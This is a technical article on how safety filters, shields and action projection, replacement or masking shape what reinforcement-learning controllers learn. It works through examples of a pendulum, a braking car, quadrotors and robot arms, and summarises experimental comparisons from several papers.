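# How safeguards and their feedback affect what a reinforcement-learning controller learns

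## How a safeguard fits into a learning controller

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. The learning program sends a command to a machine, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards commands that score well. The program does not need a complete description of the machine's physics, which is why engineers have tried reinforcement learning on drones, robot arms, cars and the cooling of data centres. But because the program learns what a command does by issuing it, it will sooner or later issue one that breaks something.

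A safeguard sits between the controller and the machine and lets through only actions that pass a safety check. It is also called a safety filter, a safety layer or a shield. It works both during and after training. During training, the machine may execute a different action from the one the controller proposed, and the controller then receives the score for the executed action. The safeguard therefore changes what the controller learns, so two safeguards that prevent the same accidents can produce controllers of different quality.

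### Learning to balance a pendulum

Take a rod on a motorised pivot, which the controller has to keep upright. The *state* is whatever one needs in order to predict the motion, here the rod's angle from the vertical, $\theta$, and its angular velocity, $\dot\theta$. The *action* $a$ is the torque of the motor. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey with experiments on this task, ignore friction and write the motion as

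$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta + \frac{1}{ml^2}\,a,$$

where $g$ is gravity, $l$ the length of the rod and $m$ its mass. The gravity term grows as the rod leans, and the torque has to work against it.

After each step the controller receives a *reward*. Farama, which publishes a widely used version of the task, sets it at

$$r = -(\theta^2 + 0.1\,\dot\theta^2 + 0.001\,a^2).$$

The best reward is 0, when the rod stands still and upright with the motor idle. *Pendulum v1* calculates the worst as about −16.27, when the rod points straight down while spinning at top speed under full torque.

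The reward immediately after an action is a poor guide to how good the action was, because a torque that quickly brings the rod upright may also swing it over the other side a moment later. Learning algorithms therefore maximise the *return*, the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less: $G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$ With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps a little over a third of its weight.

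The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters $w$. A deterministic policy gives one torque for each state. A stochastic policy gives a probability distribution over torques, and the controller samples from it, which builds in some exploration.

Many algorithms train a second network alongside the policy. This is the *critic*, an estimate $q(s,a)$ of the return that follows if the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then keeps to its policy. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, give the direction in which a deterministic policy should move as

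$$\nabla_w J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_w \pi_w(s)\;\nabla_a q(s,a)\right].$$

The second factor is the slope of the critic, which shows whether slightly more torque would raise or lower the expected return. The first factor converts this slope into changes to the network's parameters. Where the critic is flat, the slope gives no direction for changing the policy. For a stochastic policy, the update instead raises the probability of actions that did well and lowers the probability of actions that did badly.

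The critic learns from records of single steps. Each record, or *learning tuple*, holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Training moves $q(s,a)$ towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, so an error in the recorded action directly affects the critic and, through it, the policy.

Algorithms also differ in which data they can learn from. On-policy methods, such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), learn only from actions that the current policy chose, and discard the data after use. Off-policy methods, such as SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3, store past data in a buffer and reuse it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that they can learn from actions from any source, even human demonstrations. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), on-policy training is usually more stable, while off-policy training learns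 more from each sample. The distinction matters here because an action that a safeguard has altered is no longer one that the policy chose.

### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

Defining safety starts with a list of states that must never occur, such as a car inside a wall. A safeguard that predicts only the next state, and rejects any action that leads to a forbidden one, can act too late. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s², and its controller acts ten times a second. The car needs 40 metres to stop, so at 30 metres from the wall it is already too late to brake. The safeguard still allows every action there, because the car will be about 28 metres from the wall a tenth of a second later. It starts to reject actions only when the car is about two metres from the wall.

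*Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: actions that break no rule now can lead to states where breaking one later is unavoidable. The pendulum has the same problem if its motor is weak, because beyond a certain lean the motor can't overcome gravity.

A better test asks whether the car can still stop after the action. At speed $v$ and distance $d$ it can if $v^2 \le 10d$. Working this through for a car at 20 m/s gives the accelerations that remain open to it:

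| Distance to the wall | Accelerations after which the car can still stop |
|---|---|
| 45 m | all, from −5 to +3 m/s² |
| 42 m | −5 to 0 m/s² |
| 41 m | −5 to about −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | −5 m/s² only |
| less than 40 m | none |

The right-hand column shows the *safe action set*, the actions in a given state after which the system can be kept safe indefinitely. This set depends on the state and can shrink from all actions to just one within a few metres.

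The test works because from any state with $v^2 \le 10d$, some action leads to another such state, so a suitable controller can stay among them for ever. Control engineers call such a collection of states a *control-invariant set*. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, defines a set $\Omega$ as control-invariant if there is a policy $\pi$ such that the next state $f(x,\pi(x))$ lies in $\Omega$ for every $x$ in $\Omega$. If the set also contains no forbidden state, it is a safe set. In a robust version, the condition has to hold for every disturbance within stated bounds, such as gusts of wind up to a certain strength.

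Once a designer has such a set, looking one step ahead is enough after all, provided that the check compares the next state with the invariant set and not merely with the list of accidents. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, write the safe action set in this way, with $\Omega^*$ for the largest control-invariant set that avoids failure:

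$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a : \text{every possible next state lies in } \Omega^*\}.$$

Finding a safe set is easy, but finding a large one is hard. A robot that stands still and touches nothing is in a safe set, but Hsu and colleagues note that customers may return it because it does nothing. A safeguard is *permissive* if it intervenes only when an action would make later failure unavoidable. This requires the whole of $\Omega^*$, which nobody can compute for most robots of practical interest. Working safeguards therefore reject more actions than necessary. Krasowski and colleagues require that the check never pass an unsafe action, and accept that it will reject some safe ones. The number of safe actions rejected varies a lot between methods.

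### How a safeguard finds the safe actions

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis computes $\Omega^*$ itself, working backwards from the forbidden states. It assigns to each state the smallest margin to failure that the system will ever reach if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{g(s),\ \max_a \min_d V\big(f(s,a,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

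Here $g(s)$ is the present margin, which is negative inside the failure region, and $d$ now stands for the disturbance. States with $V(s)\ge 0$ make up the largest safe set. The method needs a model of the dynamics and bounds on the disturbances. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six. A related family of methods tracks sets of reachable states forward in time. These methods scale better but can handle only sets of certain shapes.

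A control barrier function replaces the exact computation with a function $h$ that is positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge. The safeguard requires that $h$ fall no faster than a rate that depends on how much of it is left, $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$, so the system slows its approach as it nears the edge. For the car, $h = 10d - v^2$ will do. With $\alpha(h) = \kappa h$ the rule becomes

$$a \le -5 + \frac{\kappa h}{2v}.$$

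At 45 metres and 20 m/s, $\kappa = 1$ forces the car to brake at 3.75 m/s² or harder, while $\kappa = 10$ permits any acceleration the car is capable of. The safe set and the physics are the same in both cases, but the choice of $\kappa$ determines whether the learner ever experiences driving fast at that distance. Barrier functions need a model in which the action enters linearly if they are to be computed quickly, and there is no general method for constructing the $h$ they require.

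At every step, a predictive safety filter searches for a sequence of actions that begins as close as possible to the proposed one, breaks no constraint, and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe, such as standstill. If the search fails, the filter falls back on the rest of the last successful plan. These filters need a model with bounds on its error, a final safe set, and a controller that can hold the system there. They tend to need less preparation than other safeguards but more computing during operation (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024, *Safety Filtering While Training*). The plan must also be long enough to reach the safe set. The car takes four seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so at that speed a filter that plans only two seconds ahead and must end at standstill would find no plan, even on an empty road.

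All these guarantees depend on the model's accuracy. If the model marks a dangerous state as harmless, the safeguard will let the machine go there. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by researchers who helped develop the technique, states this limit explicitly.

### One time step, from proposal to update

In this example, the car is at 42 metres, moving at 20 m/s, and the reward favours fast progress. The policy receives the state and proposes an acceleration of +2 m/s². The safeguard checks this against the safe action set, −5 to 0 m/s², and finds it unsafe.

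The safeguard now has to produce a different action, and the first design choice is how to do so. It could hand over to a backup controller that brakes at full force, or pick the nearest safe action, which is to coast at 0 m/s². The designer could also have restricted the policy beforehand so that it could choose only from the safe range. Suppose the safeguard picks the nearest safe action. The size of the *correction* is the distance between the proposed and executed actions, here 2 m/s².

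The car coasts. A tenth of a second later it is 40 metres from the wall, still moving at 20 m/s, and the environment returns a reward for that movement. Full braking is now the only safe action. The smallest correction kept the car safe but left it at the edge of the safe set, where the next correction may have to be much larger.

The learner then stores a tuple containing the state, the action, the reward and the next state. All but the action are facts about the world, and the designer must choose whether to record the proposed +2 or the executed 0. If the tuple contains +2, the critic learns that proposing acceleration at this point yields the result of coasting. If it contains 0, the critic learns what coasting does but nothing about proposing acceleration.

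Finally, the designer chooses whether to leave the reward alone or subtract a *correction penalty*, which lowers the reward when the safeguard changes a proposal. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, whose training loop for a small quadrotor follows this sequence, subtract an amount proportional to the squared size of the correction. A *violation penalty*, by contrast, applies only when the system breaks a constraint, so it never applies if the safeguard works. Once the reward is set, the algorithm updates the critic and policy, and the next step begins.

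These three choices affect the data to which the algorithm fits the critic, and through the critic, the policy. They don't affect whether the car hits the wall, as long as the executed action comes from the safe action set, so a designer who thinks only about safety may make them by accident. Because the choices affect learning, experimenters watch figures such as the *intervention rate*, the share of time steps in which the safeguard changes the proposed action.

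In practice, the safeguard's check also has to finish before the machine needs its next command. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other machines, adds that a safeguard needs up-to-date estimates of the state and a fallback for when its optimisation fails. Training episodes also have to start inside the safe set, because no safeguard can keep a car from hitting the wall if it starts 30 metres away at 20 m/s.

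### From shields to safety layers

The word "shield" comes from work on reactive systems, meaning hardware and software that respond continuously to inputs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied shields to learning controllers. They write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". In one example, a water tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres a second, up to one litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. An algorithm combines the rules with a coarse model of the tank into a game of 602 states between the controller and a hostile environment, then finds the states from which the controller can always win. These states form a control-invariant set. The shield forbids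 opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the tank to its limit.

Alshiekh and colleagues distinguished two positions for the shield. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield checks the learner's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. They also considered two kinds of feedback for the post-posed shield. The learner can assign the rejected action either a punishment or the ordinary reward that the replacement earned. With the ordinary reward, unsafe proposals can become part of the best policy, since the shield makes them harmless. Punishment discourages unsafe proposals but doesn't guarantee that they disappear, so the shield has to stay in place after training in both cases.

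Their experiments covered robots in small grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the water tank. The shielded learners broke no safety rule, and in most of the tasks they also learned faster; in *Seaquest* the shield made no difference to performance. The larger grid world gave an early sign that feedback matters. Learners there submitted either a single action or a ranking of three, from which the shield executed the first safe one. Only the learner that submitted rankings and received no penalties found the best route. These problems are small and have few possible actions, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be on a real machine.

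A list of safe actions is no use when the action is a torque that can take any value in a range. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, dealt with this by adding a *safety layer* to the end of the policy network, which makes the smallest change to the action that satisfies the constraints. Pham and colleagues had shortly before done something similar for a robot arm, with constraints written by hand and a numerical solver inside the network. Dalal and colleagues learned the constraints from data instead. From 1,000 episodes of random actions per task they trained a model of how a safety signal $c$, such as a temperature or a distance, changes over one step: $c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a$, where $g(s)$ is now the output of a neural network. If at most one constraint with limit $C$ is active at a time, the corrected action has a simple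 formula:

$$a^* = a - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{g(s)^\top a + c(s) - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right\}.$$

The calculation takes three lines of code and costs almost nothing to run.

This kind of safety layer also looks only one step ahead, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues object that it cannot guarantee safety at later times. Dalal and colleagues left some slack in the limits to allow for inertia, which suits systems where an action's effects show quickly. The car, however, would need 40 metres of slack at 20 m/s but only 2.5 metres at 5 m/s, so a fixed margin would be either too small for fast driving or needlessly large for slow driving. Later safeguards of this type, including the ones that Markgraf and colleagues test, still change the action as little as possible but take their constraints from control-invariant sets, barrier functions or predictive filters.

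## Replacing, projecting or masking unsafe actions

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three kinds of safeguard in their survey. Action projection changes an unsafe action as little as possible, action replacement swaps it for a safe one that need not resemble it, and action masking restricts the policy before it chooses an action. Later researchers have mostly kept these names.

### The rule behind each form

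*Replacement* leaves safe proposals alone and swaps the others. If $a$ is the proposed action and $\tilde a$ the executed one,

$$\tilde a = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s),\\ \rho(s) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where the substitute $\rho(s)$ depends on the state but not on the proposal. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), designers most often use a backup controller for this, or draw random actions until one passes the check. A backup controller always has an answer, but its job is usually to stop the machine, and a car that keeps stopping makes little progress. A random draw may turn out to be useful. How long it takes depends on the size of the safe set: if a quarter of all actions are safe, the safeguard needs four draws on average, and if 8% are safe it needs about twelve. For the car at 40 metres, where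 only full braking is safe, random drawing would practically never succeed, so this kind of safeguard needs a backup as well.

*Projection* solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{b \,\in\, \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \lVert b - a \rVert^2 .$$

A safe proposal is its own closest safe action, so it passes unchanged. If the safe set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, there is exactly one closest action. If the set also has flat sides, the problem is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly. The formula of Dalal and colleagues is the solution for a single flat side. The designer must also define "closest". When an action combines a steering angle and an acceleration, the designer has to choose how many degrees of steering count as much as 1 m/s² of braking, and that choice determines whether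 the safeguard tends to swerve or to brake.

*Masking* changes the policy before it chooses. If there is a finite list of actions, the mask sets the probability of each unsafe one to zero and scales up the rest so that they again add up to one:

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\phi(a,s)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \phi(a',s)\,\pi(a' \mid s)},$$

where $\phi$ is 1 for safe actions and 0 for unsafe ones. Suppose a policy brakes with probability 10%, coasts with 30% and accelerates with 60%. If accelerating is unsafe, the masked policy brakes with 25% and coasts with 75%. This is the usual practice in video games, where an attack command is pointless if no opponent is within reach. Reviewing that work, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, report that masking useless commands made training more efficient than penalising them, and that it coped better as the number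 of commands grew.

An action that can take any value in a range has no list to strike items from. If the safe set is a box, with one interval from $l_i$ to $u_i$ for each component of the action, the mask can instead squeeze the full range into the safe one:

$$\tilde a_i = l_i + \frac{a_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}\,(u_i - l_i).$$

For the car at 42 metres and 20 m/s, the full range of accelerations is −5 to +3 m/s² and the safe range is −5 to 0. The mask rescales every action, not only the unsafe ones, so a proposal of +2 becomes about −0.6, and a proposal to coast, which was already safe, becomes braking at about 1.9 m/s². The learner also has to cope with a scale that changes with distance. An output of +2 from the policy network produces an acceleration of 2 m/s² at 45 metres, gentle braking at 42 metres and full braking at 40 metres.

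Masking also requires the safeguard to represent the whole safe set, or a large part of it, in a form that the computer can handle at every step. Replacement and projection need to find only one safe action, which is why *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* describes them as often needing less computation.

### Masks for sets that are not boxes

A box allows each component of the action its own interval, regardless of the others. This suits few machines with several motors. For example, a drone seen from the front has one rotor on the left and one on the right. The sum of their thrusts lifts the drone and the difference tilts it, so the thrusts may have to stay nearly equal while their common level can vary a lot. If each thrust is scaled to run from −1 to 1, and the drone is safe as long as the two differ by no more than 0.2, the safe set is a diagonal strip that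 covers 19% of the square of possible actions. The largest box inside the strip covers only 1% of the square, so a box mask would exclude about 95% of the safe actions.

Stolz and colleagues devised three masks for such sets. They call the permitted actions "relevant" because the masks can exclude pointless actions as well as dangerous ones.

The *ray mask* draws a line from the centre $c$ of the safe set through the proposed action and shrinks the action towards the centre along that line:

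$$\tilde a = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{all}}(a)}\,(a - c).$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)$ and $\lambda_{\text{all}}(a)$ are the distances from the centre, in the direction of $a$, to the edge of the safe set and to the edge of the whole action space. At 42 metres the centre of the car's safe set is −2.5. The safe set ends 2.5 above the centre and the action space ends 5.5 above it. A proposal of +2 lies 4.5 above the centre, so the car executes −0.45. A proposal of −4 is unchanged, because the two sets end at the same point on the braking side. Stolz and colleagues prove that the mapping is one-to-one, so different proposals always lead to different executed actions. Markgraf and colleagues point out that projection, by contrast, sends many unsafe proposals to the same safe action.

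The *generator mask* works with zonotopes, shapes that one can build by sliding a point along several line segments in turn. Two segments in a plane trace out a parallelogram, and three a hexagon. The segments, or generators, form the columns of a matrix $G$, and every point of the shape has the form

$$\tilde a = c + G\beta, \qquad -1 \le \beta_i \le 1.$$

The policy outputs the coefficients $\beta$ instead of the action. For the drone, one generator can run along the diagonal strip and the other across it, so one output controls the common thrust and the other controls the difference. Such a parallelogram covers about 95% of the safe strip, compared with 5% for the box. When the set is a box, the generator mask is the same as the rescaling above. The calculation is a single matrix multiplication, but a complicated shape needs more generators than the action has components. The policy then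 has more outputs to learn, and several combinations of them can produce the same action.

The *distributional mask* carries over the idea from finite lists. It sets the probability density to zero outside the safe set and scales up the rest:

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\phi(a,s)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\int_{\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}} \pi(b \mid s)\,db}.$$

Nobody can sample directly from this distribution in several dimensions, so the mask uses a random walk. It starts at a point in the safe set, picks a random direction, samples a new point on that line according to the policy's density, and repeats. Stolz and colleagues take $N^3$ steps for an action with $N$ components, or 216 for each action of a robot with six motors. The integral also changes as the policy learns, and its gradient is intractable for zonotopes. Stolz and colleagues therefore treat the integral as a constant, which makes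 the updates slightly wrong.

All three masks assume that the set of safe actions is convex. If an obstacle lies straight ahead, a robot can often pass on the left or the right but not go straight, so the set is not convex. The designer then has to keep one convex piece of the set and exclude the other safe actions.

### What happens to the executed actions

The car at 42 metres shows how far the forms differ. An untrained policy might propose every acceleration from −5 to +3 m/s² with equal probability. A policy that has learned to like speed might propose accelerations around +2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that practically every proposal is unsafe. The executed actions are then as follows:

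| Form | Untrained policy | Policy that proposes about +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement by full braking | 37.5% at −5, the rest spread evenly from −5 to 0 | all at −5 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | spread evenly from −5 to 0 | spread evenly from −5 to 0 |
| Projection | 37.5% at exactly 0, the rest spread evenly from −5 to 0 | all at exactly 0 |
| Rescaling mask | spread evenly from −5 to 0 | bell curve around −0.6, standard deviation 0.3 |
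| Distributional mask | spread evenly from −5 to 0 | crowded just below 0, average −0.1 |

Projection concentrates probability on the boundary of the safe set. The executed action is as close to the proposed one as safety allows, but the next correction may have to be large, as with the car that coasted from 42 to 40 metres. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about robot arms in *X-Safe*. If projection puts every unsafe action on the boundary, the policy often has to operate close to a collision, which is difficult. Under a ray mask, the executed action reaches the boundary only if the proposed action was on the edge of the action space.

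Random replacement swaps each unsafe proposal for an action drawn at random from the whole safe set. The average executed action, −2.5 m/s², leaves the car with about a metre of braking distance to spare a moment later. The learner also gets data on many different safe actions, which is a kind of exploration. The drawback is that the replacement doesn't depend on which unsafe action was proposed. Proposals of +2 and +0.1 m/s² lead to the same mixture of safe actions, so the outcomes don't show which proposal was closer to being acceptable.

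A rescaling mask keeps the order and rough shape of the policy's choices, so a higher proposed acceleration still gives a faster car. It also narrows exploration, which reduces the spread of the bell curve from 0.5 to 0.3 at 42 metres and to zero at 40 metres. The mask makes the edge of the safe set hard to reach, because the policy has to propose the maximum of +3 just to coast at 42 metres. If the best behaviour runs along the edge, as it does when the car needs to arrive quickly, the policy has to learn extreme outputs in those states.

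### Replacement wins on the pendulum and the quadrotor

In the 2023 version of their survey, Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two tasks, a pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They ran five learning algorithms with ten random seeds and gave every safeguard the same safe set. The shared safe set matters because safeguards in different papers usually differ in both how cautious they are and how they correct actions, so readers can't tell which difference affected the results.

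Replacement did best on average and intervened least. Projection makes smaller changes, but a small correction leaves the system at the edge of the safe set, where the next proposed action is likely to need correcting too, while replacing the action with a random safe one tends to move the system back inside. The car illustrates this effect, but it is less certain whether the effect explains the results on the pendulum and the quadrotor. The intervention rate is also a better measure for replacement and projection than for masking, because a mask alters the policy before an action is proposed.

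Numerical errors sometimes made the projection solver find the optimisation infeasible. The range of safe actions becomes very narrow near the edge of the safe set. For the car at 40 metres it is the single value −5, and a rounding error in the last digit is enough to make it empty. The solver then finds no safe action, and the safeguard has to fall back on something else. Projection is more prone to these failures than the other forms because it keeps steering the system to states where the safe range is narrow. The comparison seems to have measured projection as engineers would actually run it. A more careful solver would remove some of the failures, and projection might then do somewhat better.

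For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues could mask only with centred boxes. Masking therefore limited the agent to the part of the safe set that such a box could cover, while replacement and projection could use the whole set. The drone example shows that this difference can be large.

The tasks also limit how widely the result applies. Both are balancing problems with few state variables and one or two motors, in which the controller has to stay near a single upright or hovering state. Good behaviour in these tasks stays well inside the safe set, so a random safe action does little harm, and pushing the system back towards the middle may even help. A random action would do more harm to the performance of a robot that has to get past obstacles to a destination. Krasowski and colleagues also varied the learning tuple, which accounts for part of the spread between their results. *Predictive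 Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* still cites the result in 2025, and adds that replacement is often the easiest form to implement.

### Better masks change the result on some tasks

Stolz and colleagues compared their three masks with random replacement and with unmasked PPO on four tasks. They ran ten seeds for each combination and tuned each masking method on each task with 50 trials.

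In the *Seeker* task, a point moves around a square field and must reach a goal, with a round obstacle always in the direct path. It receives 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision, and otherwise a small penalty at each step that grows with its distance from the goal. To keep the safe set convex, the safeguard excludes every action that would cross a line touching the near side of the obstacle. The second task is a quadrotor in a vertical plane whose two actions are its rotor thrusts, as in the drone example. The third is a quadrotor in three dimensions with twelve state variables and four actions. Both quadrotors must hover at a target without leaving a control-invariant set. In the last task, *Walker2D*, a simulated pair of legs learns to walk with six motors, and the mask limits their combined power. This limit is the same in every state and concerns a battery, so the task tests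 masking in general rather than its use for safety.

The table gives the average return of the trained controllers, where higher is better. The first row shows the average share of the action space that was permitted.

| | Seeker | Quadrotor, 2D | Quadrotor, 3D | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted share of actions | 70% | 28% | 25% | about 8% |
| No mask | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1.2 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
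| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not run |

On the two quadrotors, replacement and the masks end up performing about equally well, with differences no larger than the variation between runs. On the Seeker and the Walker, replacement performs far worse than the masks. The variation is also large there, with a standard deviation of about 20 for most methods on the Seeker and 993 for the ray mask on the Walker, but the gaps between replacement and the masks are larger.

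Stolz and colleagues suggest, from the first three tasks, that masking works better than replacement when the permitted share of actions is not too small. The Walker doesn't fit this rule, since it has the smallest share and the largest gap between the two methods. The kind of task seems to explain the results better. Hovering is a balancing problem, like those in the 2023 comparison. The quadrotors' safe set is also small, so a random choice from it is never very far from what the policy proposed. Walking and steering around an obstacle require a sequence of actions that fit together, and a random replacement partway through disrupts it. More than 92% of the Walker's possible actions exceed the power limit, so early in training replacement makes the legs move mostly at random.

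Replacement and masking also gave the learner different information. In these experiments, replacement was part of the environment, so PPO credited each unsafe proposal with the result of a random action that it never observed. The masks were part of the policy, so each result came from the action the policy had chosen.

Another concern about random replacement is that the Seeker learner often reached the goal during training but never did when deployed, in the ten runs that Stolz and colleagues plot. They deployed it in the usual way, with the policy giving its single preferred action in each state instead of sampling. The policy had probably come to rely on randomness to get around the obstacle. But some of the gap may be due to tuning. The learning rate selected for replacement was about two millionths, some 180 times lower than for the generator mask, so the replacement learner changed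 very little with each update.

When Stolz and colleagues removed the Walker's power limit, plain PPO reached an average return of about 2,178, but the limit would have permitted only 0.05% of its actions. The ray mask reached 1,942 without ever exceeding the limit, which is close given how much the runs vary. A mask that rules out nine tenths of the action space need not ruin performance, provided that the remaining actions allow good behaviour.

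None of the three masks was best on every task. Agents using the generator mask learned fastest on the 3D quadrotor and performed best on the Seeker task, but they did worse than those using the ray mask on the Walker, where representing the power limit took 36 generators for six motors. In initial Walker trials with 12 generators, which cover less of the permitted set, the generator mask did better than the ray mask. This suggests that a rough shape with few generators can be easier to learn from than an accurate one with many. The 3D quadrotor used a generator matrix that makes its safe set a plain box, so that result is weak evidence about the new shapes. The 2D quadrotor gives stronger evidence, because when Stolz and colleagues tried to restrict its safe set to a box, the program that computes the set often found no solution.

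Computing time varies more than performance does. A training run for the Walker took 21 minutes with no mask, 33 with the generator mask, 53 with replacement and 58 with the ray mask. It would have taken about 60 hours with the distributional mask, so the table has no entry for it. Training the Seeker took under three minutes with no mask and between 42 and 52 minutes with replacement, the generator mask or the ray mask. Most of that longer time went to computing the safe set. Replacement saved little time because these experiments computed the full set for it too.

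So masking ranked below replacement earlier at least partly because of the box-shaped mask. With better-fitting masks, masking is as good as replacement on balancing tasks and much better on two tasks that involve moving somewhere. Stolz and colleagues tested only one learning algorithm, PPO, and one kind of replacement, random actions. They did not test projection, so their results don't show how it compares with better-fitting masks.

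### Changing the action before the backup controller has to

The three forms can also be combined. In many robots, the policy chooses a new action a few times a second, and a faster controller turns it into many small movements. A safeguard that checks every small movement can intervene later, so it restricts the robot less. But when it does intervene, it usually stops the robot suddenly in the middle of an action. These stops strain the motors, are unpleasant for people nearby, and take a long time to recover from.

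In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) add a second, earlier check to a safeguard of this type. The inner safeguard, which they call a shield, plans one small movement followed by a full stop. It computes all the space the robot might occupy during that plan and all the space obstacles or people might reach in the same time. If the two don't overlap, the robot makes the movement. Otherwise, it carries out the stop from the last plan that passed, much as with a predictive safety filter.

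The outer check tests whether the policy's whole action, followed by a stop, would overlap with the space that obstacles might reach. If it would, the inner shield may have to stop the robot partway through the action. It may also never have to, because the check assumes that a person could move anywhere within reach, and most people don't. The outer layer changes the action in one of two ways, whether or not the inner shield would have had to stop the robot.

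*Proactive replacement* draws random actions, up to a fixed number, and executes the first one whose whole plan passes. If none passes, the robot executes a neutral action such as not moving. *Proactive projection* works on positions in space instead of on the action's numbers. It draws a straight line from the robot's present position $p_0$ to the position $p_V$ that it would reach at the end of the plan,

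$$g(\alpha) = p_0 + \alpha\,(p_V - p_0),$$

and looks for the largest $\alpha$ below 1 for which the segment up to $g(\alpha)$ stays clear of the obstacles. The robot then heads for that point. If the new plan fails the check, the method shortens the movement further, and after a fixed number of attempts it also falls back on the neutral action. Only when the robot is already inside a region that an obstacle might reach does it look for the nearest point outside. In the ordinary case, then, the method keeps the direction of the movement and cuts its length. This is closer in spirit to the ray mask than to finding the closest safe action, except that it leaves acceptable proposals untouched.

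Thumm and colleagues first tested these methods on Safety Gym, a benchmark in which a simulated robot drives to targets or buttons among fixed and moving obstacles. They trained for two million steps with ten seeds on each of four tasks. Proactive projection sharply reduced emergency stops on all four tasks but slightly lowered the return. Proactive replacement helped less because it often failed to find an action that passed the safety check. If 8% of actions pass, for example, ten random draws will all fail 43% of the time.

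They then trained a six-jointed arm in simulation, with five seeds, to reach a target next to a moving person. With the inner shield alone, the arm made an emergency stop in 2.5% of steps, or ten times per 400-step episode, and in up to 7.5% at the start of training. Both proactive methods cut the rate to about 0.25%, or one stop per episode. This time replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it only slightly. A third learner, which adjusted a penalty during training to keep stops below a threshold, could not both perform the task and stay within the limit, even after extensive tuning. The trained controllers also ran on a real arm, where the proactive methods gave smoother movements and let the arm move out of the person's way.

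The tenfold reduction applies to emergency stops, not to all of the safeguard's corrections, since every proactive change to the policy's actions is also a correction. Instead of stopping a movement partway through, the safeguard more often chose a different one at the start. The number of emergency stops matters most to a designer concerned about worn gears or startled colleagues. For the learner, most corrections are now ordinary movements that may still lead to the goal.

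The ranking of replacement and projection also changed between these two applications, with projection clearly better in Safety Gym and slightly worse on the arm. Drawing a replacement at random works well when there are many safe alternatives and badly when there are few, and this depends more on the surroundings than on the learning algorithm.

### Newer comparisons

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly compared projection with the ray mask. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adapted both for a type of learning in which the simulator supplies the gradient of the reward. On three control tasks, learners with a safeguard needed no more data than learners without one and performed as well or better. Walter and colleagues want a safeguard to intervene rarely, which favours projection, since the original ray mask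 moves safe actions as well as unsafe ones. They also want the executed action to respond to every change in the proposed one, which favours the ray mask.

Beaudin and colleagues applied the ray mask to real robot arms, where the main difficulty is finding the set of safe joint positions, which is too complicated to write down as a formula. For each action, their safeguard approximates part of this set with a simpler shape. It samples 1,024 joint positions around the present one and uses a simulator to check which of them involve a collision. It then makes flat cuts to exclude the colliding positions and repeats this up to twelve times. When the procedure passes its statistical test, the remaining shape has, with 99.5% confidence, no more than 2% of its volume in collision. This guarantee is weaker than those of the other safeguards discussed here, but the method needs no hand-made safety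 function and carries over from one arm to another.

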